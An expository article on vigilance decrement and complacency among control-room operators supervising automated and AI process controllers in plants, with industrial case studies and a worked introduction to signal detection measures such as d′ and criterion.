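# Vigilance Decrement and Complacency in Quiet, Highly Automated Control Rooms

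## The operator's job on a quiet shift

Vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare events, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. Both arise in work that is mainly watching equipment that nearly always works normally, and psychologists have studied them in radar crews, pilots and industrial control room staff. In a power station, gas network, waterworks or chemical plant, the operator is the person at the console who watches the process and can intervene. A whole shift may pass without an anomaly, a departure from normal running that needs a person's attention, whether or not it triggers an alarm. Automatic equipment has long done most of the minute-by-minute control in these plants. Some now add an AI controller, a learned program that adjusts valves, setpoints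 or switches without a person approving each change, and it takes over part of the routine work the operator still had.

### The control room

A few people in a control room run a plant that they mostly cannot see. Sensors send temperatures, pressures, flows and levels to gauges and screens, and control loops do most of the adjusting. A loop compares a measured value with a target, the setpoint, and moves a valve or changes a pump's speed to close the gap. If the level in a tank drops below its setpoint, for example, the loop opens the feed valve a little, then closes it again when the level recovers. The loop does this without anyone watching. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes modern digital systems that also monitor the plant and diagnose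 and predict faults.

An alarm is a sound or visual signal triggered when a measured value crosses a set limit. A nuclear control room has hundreds of them, according to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors. Typically a horn sounds and a labelled tile flashes. The operator silences the horn, tells the supervisor, checks that no other alarm has come in at the same moment, acknowledges the tile and follows the written procedure for that alarm. The procedure lists possible causes and required actions, and includes checking a second instrument to see whether the alarm is genuine. Automatic shutdown systems back up the alarms by stopping the process without operator action, which in a reactor is called a trip, or scram.

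The operator supervises all of this equipment. The NRC describes rules under which operators trip the reactor by hand whenever its safety is in jeopardy, start safety systems that should have started on their own, and take manual control when a process controller fails and time is short. To carry out any of these duties, someone must first notice that the automatic equipment is going wrong.

### Twelve hours at the controls

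A US reactor unit typically has two licensed operators at the panels. The operator at the controls watches the panels and makes routine adjustments to power, level and pressure, often under rules that restrict phone and internet use. The second operator runs tests and handles other tasks that would distract the first. A unit supervisor directs them both, a shift manager is responsible for the whole plant, and unlicensed operators make rounds of the buildings. This crew is large compared with that of a water or gas control room, which may have one person at night.

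In a *Case Study* of nuclear control-room operators, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1991) reported that eight-hour shifts usually started at 8 a.m., 4 p.m. and midnight, but 23 plants had by then switched to twelve-hour shifts. A quiet twelve-hour day might run as follows. The morning times come from a plant worker's post in an online thread, *questions about civ nuke power*. He works out in the plant, so they fit the console operator only roughly.

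At 06:15 the outgoing operator hands over. The incoming operator reviews out-of-service equipment, valves or switches in unusual positions, and procedures the last crew left unfinished, then tells the crew that they have taken the controls. At 06:45 the crew meets, usually led by the shift manager, and each member reports on their own area.

By 07:15 the room is quiet, and the operator walks along the boards reading the instruments. According to Vault, a publisher of career guides, operators write down the values in formal rounds four times every 24 hours, or about twice in a twelve-hour shift. A computer produces a reading of the unit's power every hour.

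Around 08:00 the field operators set out for two or three hours with radios and handheld computers. They take readings, top up or drain equipment, and investigate control room alarms that concern their area. Some of the control room operator's calls on a quiet morning are with them.

Later in the morning the second operator runs a test that will set off an alarm. The crew expects it, so in seconds they silence the horn, call the alarm "expected", check that no other tile has lit, and acknowledge it. A faulty circuit that keeps setting off the same alarm causes more trouble. The NRC warns that people naturally assume the familiar alarm is sounding again and can miss a new one.

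Lunch is at 11:00, and whoever has the controls must hand them to another operator before leaving the area. In the afternoon, the operator does administrative work, takes calls from maintenance staff and makes small adjustments to power. US plants usually run at 100 percent of their licensed power, so normal fluctuations briefly push the reading slightly over the limit, and the operator must act before the two-hour average exceeds it. On a quiet day, these adjustments may be the closest the operator comes to manual control. The next crew arrives at about 18:15.

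Operators spend the rest of the time watching. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu write in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations* that long periods of low task load are typical of nuclear control rooms, and that an operator may have to go from hours of low load to a high load.

### Basic terms

A person checking cartons of eggs on a conveyor can illustrate most of the terms researchers use for this kind of watching. The event rate is how many items, normal or not, the checker judges in a given time, say twenty cartons a minute. The signal rate is how many of those items are real anomalies, perhaps three cartons an hour with a cracked egg. Pulling out a cracked carton is a hit, and pulling out a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of cracked cartons that the checker pulls out, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones. A checker who pulled out every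 carton would have a perfect hit rate, so psychologists use both rates to work out sensitivity (d′), which is how well the checker tells cracked from sound, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the checker needs before acting. If the checker catches nine cracked cartons in ten during the first 15 minutes and only seven in ten by the end of the hour, that is a vigilance decrement.

A lapse is a period of paying no attention at all, as when a reader reaches the end of a page without taking any of it in. A bank customer who no longer opens the statements because the bank has never made a mistake is complacent.

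These terms apply less neatly to control rooms than to egg belts, because nothing presents the gauges one at a time and the operator largely sets the event rate by choosing where to look. An operator who toured the boards every quarter of an hour and checked 40 readings each time would make 1,920 judgements in a twelve-hour shift. If an anomaly that sets off no alarm turned up once in fifty shifts, the operator would check about 96,000 readings for each one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how low the signal rate in a quiet control room can be, and how hard it would be to reproduce in a laboratory session of an hour or two.

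Vigilance decrement, complacency and sleepiness have different causes, though people often confuse them. Vigilance decrement depends on time on watch, and can appear in a rested person at midday, looking at a display with no automation behind it. Complacency depends on what the operator has seen the automation do. Someone who has watched a controller work properly for two years may check it too seldom from the first minute of the shift, even when wide awake. Sleepiness depends on the time of day and how much the person has slept. The *Case Study* also lists monitoring, which requires constant low-level vigilance and no movement, as a possible cause of sleepiness and fatigue. The operators who slept on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear station, which the NRC shut down in 1987, were not showing vigilance decrement.

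Which remedy works depends on the cause. A ten-minute break may help an operator whose detection has declined over the past hour, but it will not correct an operator's excessive trust in the controller, and it does little for someone who has been awake for twenty hours. The causes also add up. At 4 a.m., in the tenth hour of a shift, beside a controller that has never failed, all three make a missed anomaly more likely, and an investigator cannot tell from one miss which was responsible.

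### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues against relying on an operator to step in when automation fails. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything that can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that may come with little support. The operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over goes badly because unused skills fade, and because a person who has not been controlling the process has no up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Researchers still draw on the paper. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take from it the use of "irony" for a solution that makes its problem bigger.

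Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that after roughly 30 minutes even a highly motivated person can no longer keep "effective visual attention" on a display or instrument "on which very little happens". She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is humanly impossible and that alarms with sound must do it instead. Somebody still has to notice when the alarm system itself is faulty, but she did not expect the operator to, because people do not effectively monitor automatic equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log is the classic way to force attention, but she thought little of it because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

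Another part of her argument would hold even for an operator who never tired. The plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, taking more factors into account and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of those decisions can be trusted. Automatic control can also hide a failure. If a tank springs a slow leak, its control loop opens the feed valve a little further each hour to keep the level constant, so an operator watching the level sees no change until the valve can open no further.

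The half-hour claim is the part that people repeat most readily. It covers looking, not listening, and only sources on which very little happens. Whether it holds depends on the meaning of "effective", which she did not define. A US National Research Council chapter, *Vigilance and Target Detection*, gives Mackworth's result as a fall of about 10 percent in detection accuracy after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. That is a real loss, but the observer still detects most of what they detected at the start. Calling the task impossible also assumes that the plant cannot tolerate the misses, which will be true of only some faults. The *Case Study* makes a milder claim, that error increases after about half an hour of continuous vigilance, which is closer to what the experiment found.

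Some research also casts doubt on whether control-room monitoring is a vigilance task. Emilie Roth, in *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, described a field study at two Canadian nuclear plants and concluded that monitoring in normal operation is better understood as problem-solving than as vigilance. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), a paper on the same work, reports that it covered 27 operators and more than 200 hours of observation and interviews. The operators actively improved their own displays, finding ways to suppress meaningless changes, make important information stand out, and get information that the designers had not planned to provide. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, a later paper from this research, concludes that the difficulty does not lie in picking subtle signs out of a quiet background. A follow-up in a more automated plant, *More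 About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, covered 11 operators over about 88 hours. They managed their own workload to stay within what they could handle, and the computer-based control room required them to know more about the interface.

These observations and interviews are good evidence that operators do much more than watch dials, but weaker evidence that they catch the anomalies they need to, because these methods don't show how many anomalies operators miss. The operators studied were also working on the plant. Bainbridge accepted that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they control, though they may do no better than a pure monitor on the others. If working on the plant keeps operators' attention on it, an AI controller that takes over that work moves the job towards the monitoring job she described, though how far is an empirical question.

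A plant manager may have to decide whether to accept an AI controller, or a regulator whether to approve it, before these questions are settled. Either one needs to know, for each kind of controller fault, the probability that the operator will report it while there is still time to act. When a fault drives a value past an alarm limit, a horn sounds, and the operator mainly needs to be awake and near the console. When the controller drifts without crossing any limit, the operator has to notice unprompted, and the chance of that depends on the hour, the time since the last break and the controller's record so far. An operator who never misses an alarm might have a one-in-three chance of spotting a slow drift on a night shift, and the plant would need another safeguard for that fault.

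## Listing the faults that only the operator would catch

Before judging the operator, a manager needs a list of the faults that only the operator could catch in time. Most faults will not be on it, because automatic equipment responds to them. A failed pump sets off an alarm, and a sudden rise in pressure shuts the unit down. To make the list, engineers can trace each fault they know to be possible through the automatic layers that might catch it, and keep those that no layer would catch early enough.

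### The layers of detection

A control loop returns a value to its setpoint in the same way whether a cold night or a cracked pipe disturbed it. Loops therefore cancel the effects of many faults without reporting them.

An AI controller does similar work across several variables at once. It may move valves directly or set the targets that ordinary loops follow. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes both uses from software that only proposes a target to an operator. A program that reads dozens of sensors could in principle detect a pattern that no single loop responds to, but it will alert the operator only if its designers built it to do so.

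An alarm catches a fault only if the fault changes something the plant measures, the sensor reads correctly, and the change is large enough to cross the alarm limit. Automatic shutdown works in much the same way, but with wider limits and ideally its own sensors. The control system in Yokogawa's trial also had interlocks, which stop equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold, and it worked alongside emergency shut-off and fire protection systems.

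People away from the console can catch faults too. A field operator may find a puddle, and a laboratory technician may find that a product sample is out of specification.

For each fault, the engineers write down which measured values it changes, whether a control loop or the AI controller would cancel the change, which alarm reads the same sensor, and whether the shutdown system has a separate sensor. A fault stays on the operator's list if the controller cancels its effect, or if every alarm that might detect it depends on the failed sensor.

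### Faults that pass every layer for a time

Slow drift is the simplest case. Suppose a column should run at 80 °C, with alarms at 75 and 85 °C. If nothing controls the temperature and it rises by 0.1 °C an hour, the alarm sounds after 50 hours, and the product may have been out of specification for most of that time. A drifting sensor is worse when a loop controls the temperature, because the alarm never sounds. If the sensor reads 0.1 °C lower every hour, the loop adds heat to keep the reading at 80 °C. After 50 hours the column is at 85 °C, but the alarm uses the same reading as the loop.

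A sensor can also stick at a plausible value. Say the setpoint for a tank's level is 50 percent and the sensor sticks at 49. Most loops respond to how long a gap between the reading and the setpoint has lasted, as well as to its size, so this loop keeps opening the feed valve further. The tank overfills while the display shows 49. If the high-level alarm uses the same sensor, the only protection is a second sensor or a person who notices that the displayed level has stopped moving. Good control makes this harder to notice because it normally keeps the level almost still.

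A controller that is working correctly can mask a leak. Bainbridge's example of a leaking tank is easier to judge with some invented numbers. The tank normally takes in and sends out 50 cubic metres an hour, and its feed valve can pass 100. A leak starts from zero, and its rate rises by one cubic metre an hour every hour. The low-level alarm sounds when the tank has lost 10 cubic metres, and the plant trips at 20.

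With the valve fixed, the tank has lost t²/2 cubic metres after t hours, so the alarm sounds after about 4.5 hours. With a controller, the valve opens a little further each hour and keeps the level constant for 50 hours, until it is fully open. The level then starts to fall, and the alarm sounds about 4.5 hours later. By then the leak has let out nearly 1,500 cubic metres instead of 10. In both cases the operator has just under two hours between the alarm and the trip, but with the controller the leak is twelve times as large when they start looking for it.

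For those 50 hours, a little over four twelve-hour shifts, the screen showed the feed valve opening steadily and more flowing in than out. No alarm covered either. If engineers add an alarm on the valve's position, this fault comes off the operator's list.

Fouling is a slower version of the same problem. As deposits build up in a heat exchanger, the controller adds steam to hold the temperature. Steam use rises over weeks, but it also varies with weather and production rate. At first the extra steam only costs money. Later the steam valve is nearly fully open, and the column has almost no spare heating capacity for a cold night.

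### The ENEOS Materials column

The most detailed public account of an AI controller taking over an operator's work concerns a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that belonged to the chemical company JSR until that part of JSR became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with nearly the same boiling point. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much of the plant's waste heat, and as little steam, as they could. Neither ordinary control loops nor more advanced conventional control could handle the disturbances caused by rain or sudden changes in air temperature. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report in the trade magazine Control Global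 on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

Sakura said his team left alone the loops that already worked and looked for a process that still needed frequent operator actions. They therefore aimed the AI controller at the manual work that earlier automation had left to operators, which may be most of the active work in a quiet control room.

Yokogawa supplied the controller, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns from a score for each result. It learned on a simulator of the plant in about 30 trials, and engineers then checked its choices against past and live operating data. For six months it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed, typing the settings they accepted into the control system. After that the controller moved the valves itself, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active,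 and operators could switch back to conventional operation.

The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The project had required at least 30 days, as Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, and the run ended because the plant was due for maintenance. Yokogawa (2023) reported that over almost a year the controller coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and used 40 percent less steam than manual control. By Sakura's talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, it had been in routine use for more than four years.

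One round of adjustments every 15 minutes comes to 48 in a twelve-hour shift and 3,360 over 840 hours. The controller reduced that to none. JSR and Yokogawa wrote in their trial report that only monitoring was needed and that "basically" no human intervention was required.

There is little reason to doubt the main claim. The company made a commercial decision to keep using the controller when it could have gone back to manual control, and the Japanese industry ministry subsidised the trial. But Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and the other detailed accounts come from the companies or their staff. The two research papers that the trial report cites both study a simulated plant for a different process, vinyl acetate production. The evidence also covers only one column, with all its other protections still in place.

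The larger gap is that none of these accounts gives the number of alarms, sensor failures or leaks during the 35 days or the four years since. They are good evidence that the controller can do the operators' routine work, but they contain almost no information about what happens when something else in the plant breaks.

The record also depends on what counts as a takeover. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The run had zero takeovers, but some operators evidently wanted to step in. It would be useful to know what worried each caller and whether they were right, but Yokogawa does not report this.

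The companies' accounts also differ about which controller ran for years without trouble. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same model had stayed in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story describes a new, more stable version starting in April 2022. If engineers have replaced the model, some of those years belong to the earlier version, and a manager should ask how many hours the current one has run.

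### Fadhili, Port Arthur and Borouge

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger job. Yokogawa (2025) reported that at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal, which uses an amine solution to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The company introduced the agents in three phases. Its initial results were 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less power, and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. Yokogawa supplied the system and published these results while the detailed evaluation was still under way. It gave no number for the decrease in manual intervention, so people outside the plant cannot work out how many actions operators still take per shift.

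Advisory software leaves those actions with the operator. Honeywell (2025), the US maker of control systems, reported that in a pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, its software forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), based on a talk by the refinery's engineer Frederic Robert, identifies them as dips in steam pressure. The warning gave operators time to switch off less important equipment and keep a compressor running. That is useful, but neither account gives the number of dips the software missed or the number it predicted that never came, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The five successes could come from a very good predictor or from one that warns too often.

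Honeywell's work at Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify. After trials in 2025, the two companies completed a proof of concept in a live production unit at Ruwais. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* (2026) lists efficiency gains of up to 20 percent, 20 percent less downtime and operating costs up to 15 percent lower, all described as potential. In June 2026 Honeywell launched the resulting product, Experion Cognition, which makes both recommendations and automated decisions (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell does not specify which decisions the software made on its own at Ruwais, or how often an operator overruled it. Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, said the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", though Borouge still plans further demonstrations before it decides how widely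 to use the technology.

A manager should therefore treat Borouge as a statement of intent. Of these sites, only the ENEOS column has clear counts of the manual work before and after.

### The makers' case

Suppliers argue that all this frees operators for better work. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Axel Lorenz of Siemens says operators spend much of their time watching screens, acknowledging alarms, looking for causes and finding the right procedure. He expects them to spend more time on exceptions and supervise more of the plant. Henrik Hahn of the chemical company Evonik wants software to take over repetitive and time-critical tasks so people can work on problems, quality and safety. Siemens and Evonik consider autonomy necessary, partly because many chemical plants have an ageing workforce and struggle to find skilled replacements. Honeywell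 claims its software helps less experienced operators run a plant with a veteran's knowledge.

Part of this argument is convincing. Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes is a poor use of a skilled operator, and it pulls their attention to one column 48 times a shift, when something may be going wrong elsewhere. The staff at Yokkaichi described the workload as heavy and had wanted to automate it for years. An operator who uses the free time to compare flows and check valve positions would be better able to catch a hidden leak than one always busy with the column.

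It is unclear whether operators use their free time to look for hidden faults. Accounts of the ENEOS column mention less work and less stress, but they give no measurements of either and don't describe what operators did instead. Suppliers also plan to fill the free time with more work. Honeywell presents a wider scope of responsibility for each operator as a benefit, but an operator who moves from one unit to three has to find the hidden faults in all three.

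An operator also has to notice an exception before handling it. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, told Chemical Processing that a human is still needed to make sure the AI does not go "haywire". Sundeep Ravande, who runs the software company Innovapptive, compares the arrangement to a self-driving car with a person in the driver's seat, alert and ready to intervene. So the makers' case relies on the sustained monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

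Automation is also taking over the exceptions that are easiest to describe. The consultancy ARC Advisory Group rates plants from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the plant largely runs itself. At level 3 the automation recognises and corrects defined abnormal conditions, and at level 4 it makes some decisions by itself, such as starting a standby pump. In a Schneider Electric survey, 400 energy and chemical executives rated their own organisations 3.52 on average. These self-ratings may be too high, but as plants move up the scale, the faults left to the operator are increasingly the ones that nobody defined in advance.

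### What an AI controller changes

Automation reduces the number of routine actions. In the ENEOS case, rounds fell from 48 a shift to none. Each round had also made somebody look at the column, so a plant that removes the rounds may also lose inspections that it never counted as such.

How often a person must take over from the controller is harder to estimate. If the need arises at random at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. A run of 840 hours with no need for a takeover therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than one every 280 hours, or about one in 23 twelve-hour shifts. Four such years would lower the limit to about one every 16 months. But Sakura claims only that those years had no model-related problems, which doesn't cover faults such as a stuck sensor or a leaking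 pipe.

Faults also look different under AI control. An operator who sets a valve by hand knows roughly where it should be, so a valve that needs to be further open than usual is a clue to a leak. The staff at Yokkaichi say the AI sometimes moves the valves in ways that no human would think of. If odd valve positions are normal, they are no longer much of a clue. But steadier control may make other signs easier to notice. Hasegawa notes that the results of manual adjustment had varied with the operator's skill. That variation would have made a small rise in steam use hard to see. With one controller always in use, the same rise might stand out.

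The time to act also changes, becoming shorter for some faults and longer for others. If the AI controller stops, someone has to start adjusting the valves again within about 15 minutes, because that is how often the column used to need it, and the operator on duty may not have done it for years. If the controller compensates for a fault, the operator has much longer, perhaps days, but nothing on the screen alerts them until most of that time has passed.

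### A sample fault list

The list below is for one imaginary column with an AI controller. It is illustrative, and all the frequencies and times are invented.

| Fault | Who or what detects it first | Expected frequency | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pump stops | Low-flow alarm | Twice a year | 10 minutes |
| AI controller loses its connection and stops | Control-system alarm | Four times a year | 15 minutes |
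| Pressure rises fast | Automatic shutdown | Once in ten years | Seconds |
| Heat exchanger fouls and the controller adds steam | Operator, from the trend in steam use | Once a year | Weeks |
| Level sensor sticks near its setpoint | Operator, from a flat trace or a second instrument | Once in three years | 2 to 8 hours |
| Temperature sensor drifts and the controller overheats the column | Operator or laboratory | Once in two years | 1 to 2 days |
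| Controller holds the level while product quality slips | Laboratory or operator | Once in two years | One shift |
| Internal leak grows and the feed valve makes up the loss | Operator, by comparing flows | Once in five years | 2 days |

Only the operator, with some help from the laboratory, would catch the faults in the last five rows. Together these occur about 2.5 times a year, or once in roughly 290 twelve-hour shifts. At a console that covers six such columns, one would occur about every 48 shifts.

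A real plant can get the frequencies for the first three rows from its alarm and maintenance logs. Those logs will understate the other five, because people can't record faults they don't notice. Better sources for those five are calibration records, which show how often technicians found a sensor reading wrongly, and shutdown inspections, which reveal fouled exchangers and leaking tubes.

The time column matters as much as the frequency. A fault that must be caught within two hours will probably have one operator looking for it. If there are two days to catch it, it will pass through about four handovers, and each incoming operator will have a chance to notice it. By then, though, the valve has been creeping open for hours, and its position may look normal.

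## Measuring whether the operator would notice

Each fault on the operator's list needs an estimate of the chance that the operator will report it in time. The hit rate alone can mislead. An operator who calls a technician at every small wobble will catch nearly all the real faults but also raise many false alarms. Another operator may be just as good at telling faults from normal running but catch fewer because they call only when they are sure. Signal detection theory measures separately how well someone tells anomalies from normal running and how readily they report one. Psychologists began applying it to vigilance in the early 1960s, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research.

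### Two curves and a cut-off

A fouled heat exchanger raises steam use, but so can changes in weather or production rate. Each time the operator looks at the steam trend, they form an impression of how far it is above what the weather would explain. In the theory, the strength of that impression is a single number called the evidence. With a clean exchanger the evidence is usually near zero, but it varies from look to look because the plant is not perfectly steady and the operator's estimate is rough. The values from many looks form a bell curve. With a fouled exchanger they form a similar curve further to the right. If the deposits are slight, the curves overlap, and some clean days look worse than some fouled ones.

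The operator must choose a cut-off and report whenever the evidence exceeds it. The hit rate, H, is the share of the fouled curve to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the clean curve to the right of it. A stricter cut-off lowers both rates. Moving the curves apart, for instance with a display that corrects steam use for the weather, can raise H and lower F at the same time.

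Specialists have confused these two changes. At a symposium in 1961, one participant reported that observers made fewer false reports and more correct ones with practice, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent pointed out that stricter criteria would have reduced correct reports too, so practice must have separated the curves.

Researchers calculate the two measures with a function, z, that turns a share into a position on a bell curve. The value z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Shares below one half give negative values, such as z(0.05) = −1.645. Spreadsheets calculate z with NORM.S.INV.

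Suppose both curves are equally wide, with the clean curve centred at 0 and the fouled curve at d′, and the cut-off at k. F is the share of the clean curve above k, so k = −z(F). The fouled curve's centre is d′ − k above the cut-off, so z(H) = d′ − k. Combining the two gives the sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off, or k − d′/2, which works out as:

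c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A value of zero means that the observer leans neither way, and a positive value means that they are reluctant to report.

Suppose an operator has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 early in a watch. Then z(H) is 1.282 and z(F) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. Later in the watch, the hit rate has dropped to 0.70 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01. Now z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −2.326, so d′ is 2.85 and c is 0.90. The operator now misses three times as many anomalies, but can tell them from normal running almost as well. The misses have increased mainly because the operator needs more evidence before reporting an anomaly.

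In a quiet control room, a strict criterion may be sensible. The operator imagined earlier, who checks about 96,000 readings for each silent anomaly, would raise 960 false reports per real anomaly at a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Keeping that to one false report would require a rate of about 0.00001. With a d′ of 2.93, that criterion would give a hit rate of only about 9 percent per look. Real operators do better because a growing fault gives them many looks and they can check a second instrument before calling anyone. Even so, a strict criterion could explain why an operator with good eyesight and a good display reports very little.

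The theory also makes assumptions that may not hold in a control room. *Lessons Lost the Watching*, a review of vigilance research by the US research organisation MITRE, questions whether the two curves have equal widths, whether people can reduce varied sensory input to one scale, and whether observers are always rational. The second doubt matters most here, because an operator who suspects a leak may be weighing two flows, a valve position and a remark at handover, and nobody knows whether these combine into a single number. MITRE still considers the theory a good model for research.

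### The false-alarm floor

The calculation goes wrong when false alarms are so rare that an experiment cannot measure them. Suppose the hit rate again falls from 0.90 to 0.70, but the recorded false-alarm rate stays at 0.01. d′ then falls from 3.61 to 2.85, which looks like a substantial loss of sensitivity.

A fall in the hit rate to 0.70 might not mean that the operator has lost sensitivity. If the operator had kept a d′ of 3.61 and merely become more cautious, that hit rate would go with a false-alarm rate of about 0.001. Distinguishing 0.001 from 0.01 takes many normal items. With 90 in a block, an observer whose true rate is 0.01 has a 40 percent chance of making no false alarms, and one whose true rate is 0.001 has a 91 percent chance. Researchers cannot use a rate of zero in the formula, because z(0) is infinite, so they substitute a small value, often the same one for every block.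 Using the same value makes a pure change of criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. It also hides part of the change of criterion. In this example, a false-alarm rate fixed at 0.01 would give a c of 0.90, when c had really risen to 1.28.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that tasks in much of the recent research had become so short or so easy that observers made hardly any false alarms. A growing reluctance to respond could therefore be mistaken for a declining ability to see.

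Researchers tested the idea online. People watched words appear one at a time and responded to any four-legged animal. In one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. A second group also saw lures, which were creatures without four legs such as a canary or a lobster, as often as targets. The lures caused enough false alarms that the rate had room to fall. When the researchers counted responses to every word, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they compared only targets with lures, people still became more cautious, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

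Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They agreed that rare false alarms are a real limitation of the theory, but pointed out that this problem distorts c as well as d′, because both are calculated from the same two rates. Rare false alarms therefore can't be a reason to doubt a loss of sensitivity but accept a change of criterion. They also objected to the lures, because three kinds of word produce three curves, possibly two cut-offs, and three different sensitivities, depending on which two kinds the researcher compares. They added that the task took 12 minutes, at a place and time that each participant chose, whereas most vigilance experiments last from half an hour to several hours.

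The same group then ran the lure task in a laboratory for *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018), giving 130 students the original words at the original pace, with ten targets in each block of 100 words. Like the online participants, the students became more cautious over time. But A′, another common index of sensitivity, had fallen over time online, while both A′ and d′ rose in the laboratory. The lures were meant only to raise false alarms, but they also lowered the number of real targets that people caught, which supports the complaint that they change the task. Ten targets per block is also very few, because each participant's hit rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points.

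The lure experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people lose the ability to detect signals, but the warning about the floor doesn't depend on it, because anyone can check that warning by calculation.

A further problem with A′ is that it can fall when only the observer's criterion changes. Many researchers chose it because it supposedly requires no assumptions about the shape of the curves. It runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and the usual formula is A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F)/[4H(1 − F)]. McCarley, Yamani and Gyles simulated observers whose true sensitivity never changed. As Klein and Feltmate describe the results, A′ fell whenever the simulated observers moved away from a neutral criterion in either direction. In the first example above, d′ hardly moves as the hit rate falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.01, but A′ drops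 from 0.96 to 0.92. In an earlier experiment, Feltmate, Klein and a colleague found a fall of about 0.02 in A′ and reported it as a loss of sensitivity, but a change of criterion alone could produce a fall of that size. In the simulations, an index called Az performed well when the researchers first added 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

Another solution is to design tests that produce more false alarms. In 1970 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, and Alfred Kristofferson advised vigilance researchers to use signals faint enough to give a d′ between 1 and 2, and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2 percent. Harry Jerison, a longtime vigilance researcher, objected to this kind of advice. He thought observers who make few false alarms are part of the problem researchers set out to study, and that an experiment designed to draw more false alarms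 from them may no longer be a test of sustained attention.

Jerison's objection applies strongly to control rooms, where a false report can send a technician across the site at night and operators learn to avoid making them. A manager who only wants to know how many faults will be missed can use the hit rate at the operator's normal level of caution, and record the burden of false reports separately. The manager needs d′ and c to decide what to change, because a better display may do little for an operator who already sees the signs but doesn't report them. Asking operators how confident they are is one way to tell whether they miss the signs or see them and don't report them. Observers who mark each item as "sure" or "not sure", as in Broadbent's experiments, in effect show where they would put several cut-offs, including lenient ones that produce enough false alarms to measure.

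### Separating lapses from the rest

Both d′ and c assume that the observer was attending. An operator who is daydreaming or briefly asleep responds to nothing, which lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the operator from the first example, with rates of 0.90 and 0.05, lapses a fifth of the time and reports nothing during lapses, the measured rates become 0.72 and 0.04, giving a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58. These values suggest that the operator has become less sensitive and more cautious, although their sensitivity and caution while attending have not changed.

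More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that a yes-or-no test yields only two numbers, the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). The researcher wants to know four: sensitivity, criterion, how often the observer lapses, and how often they guess "yes" during a lapse.

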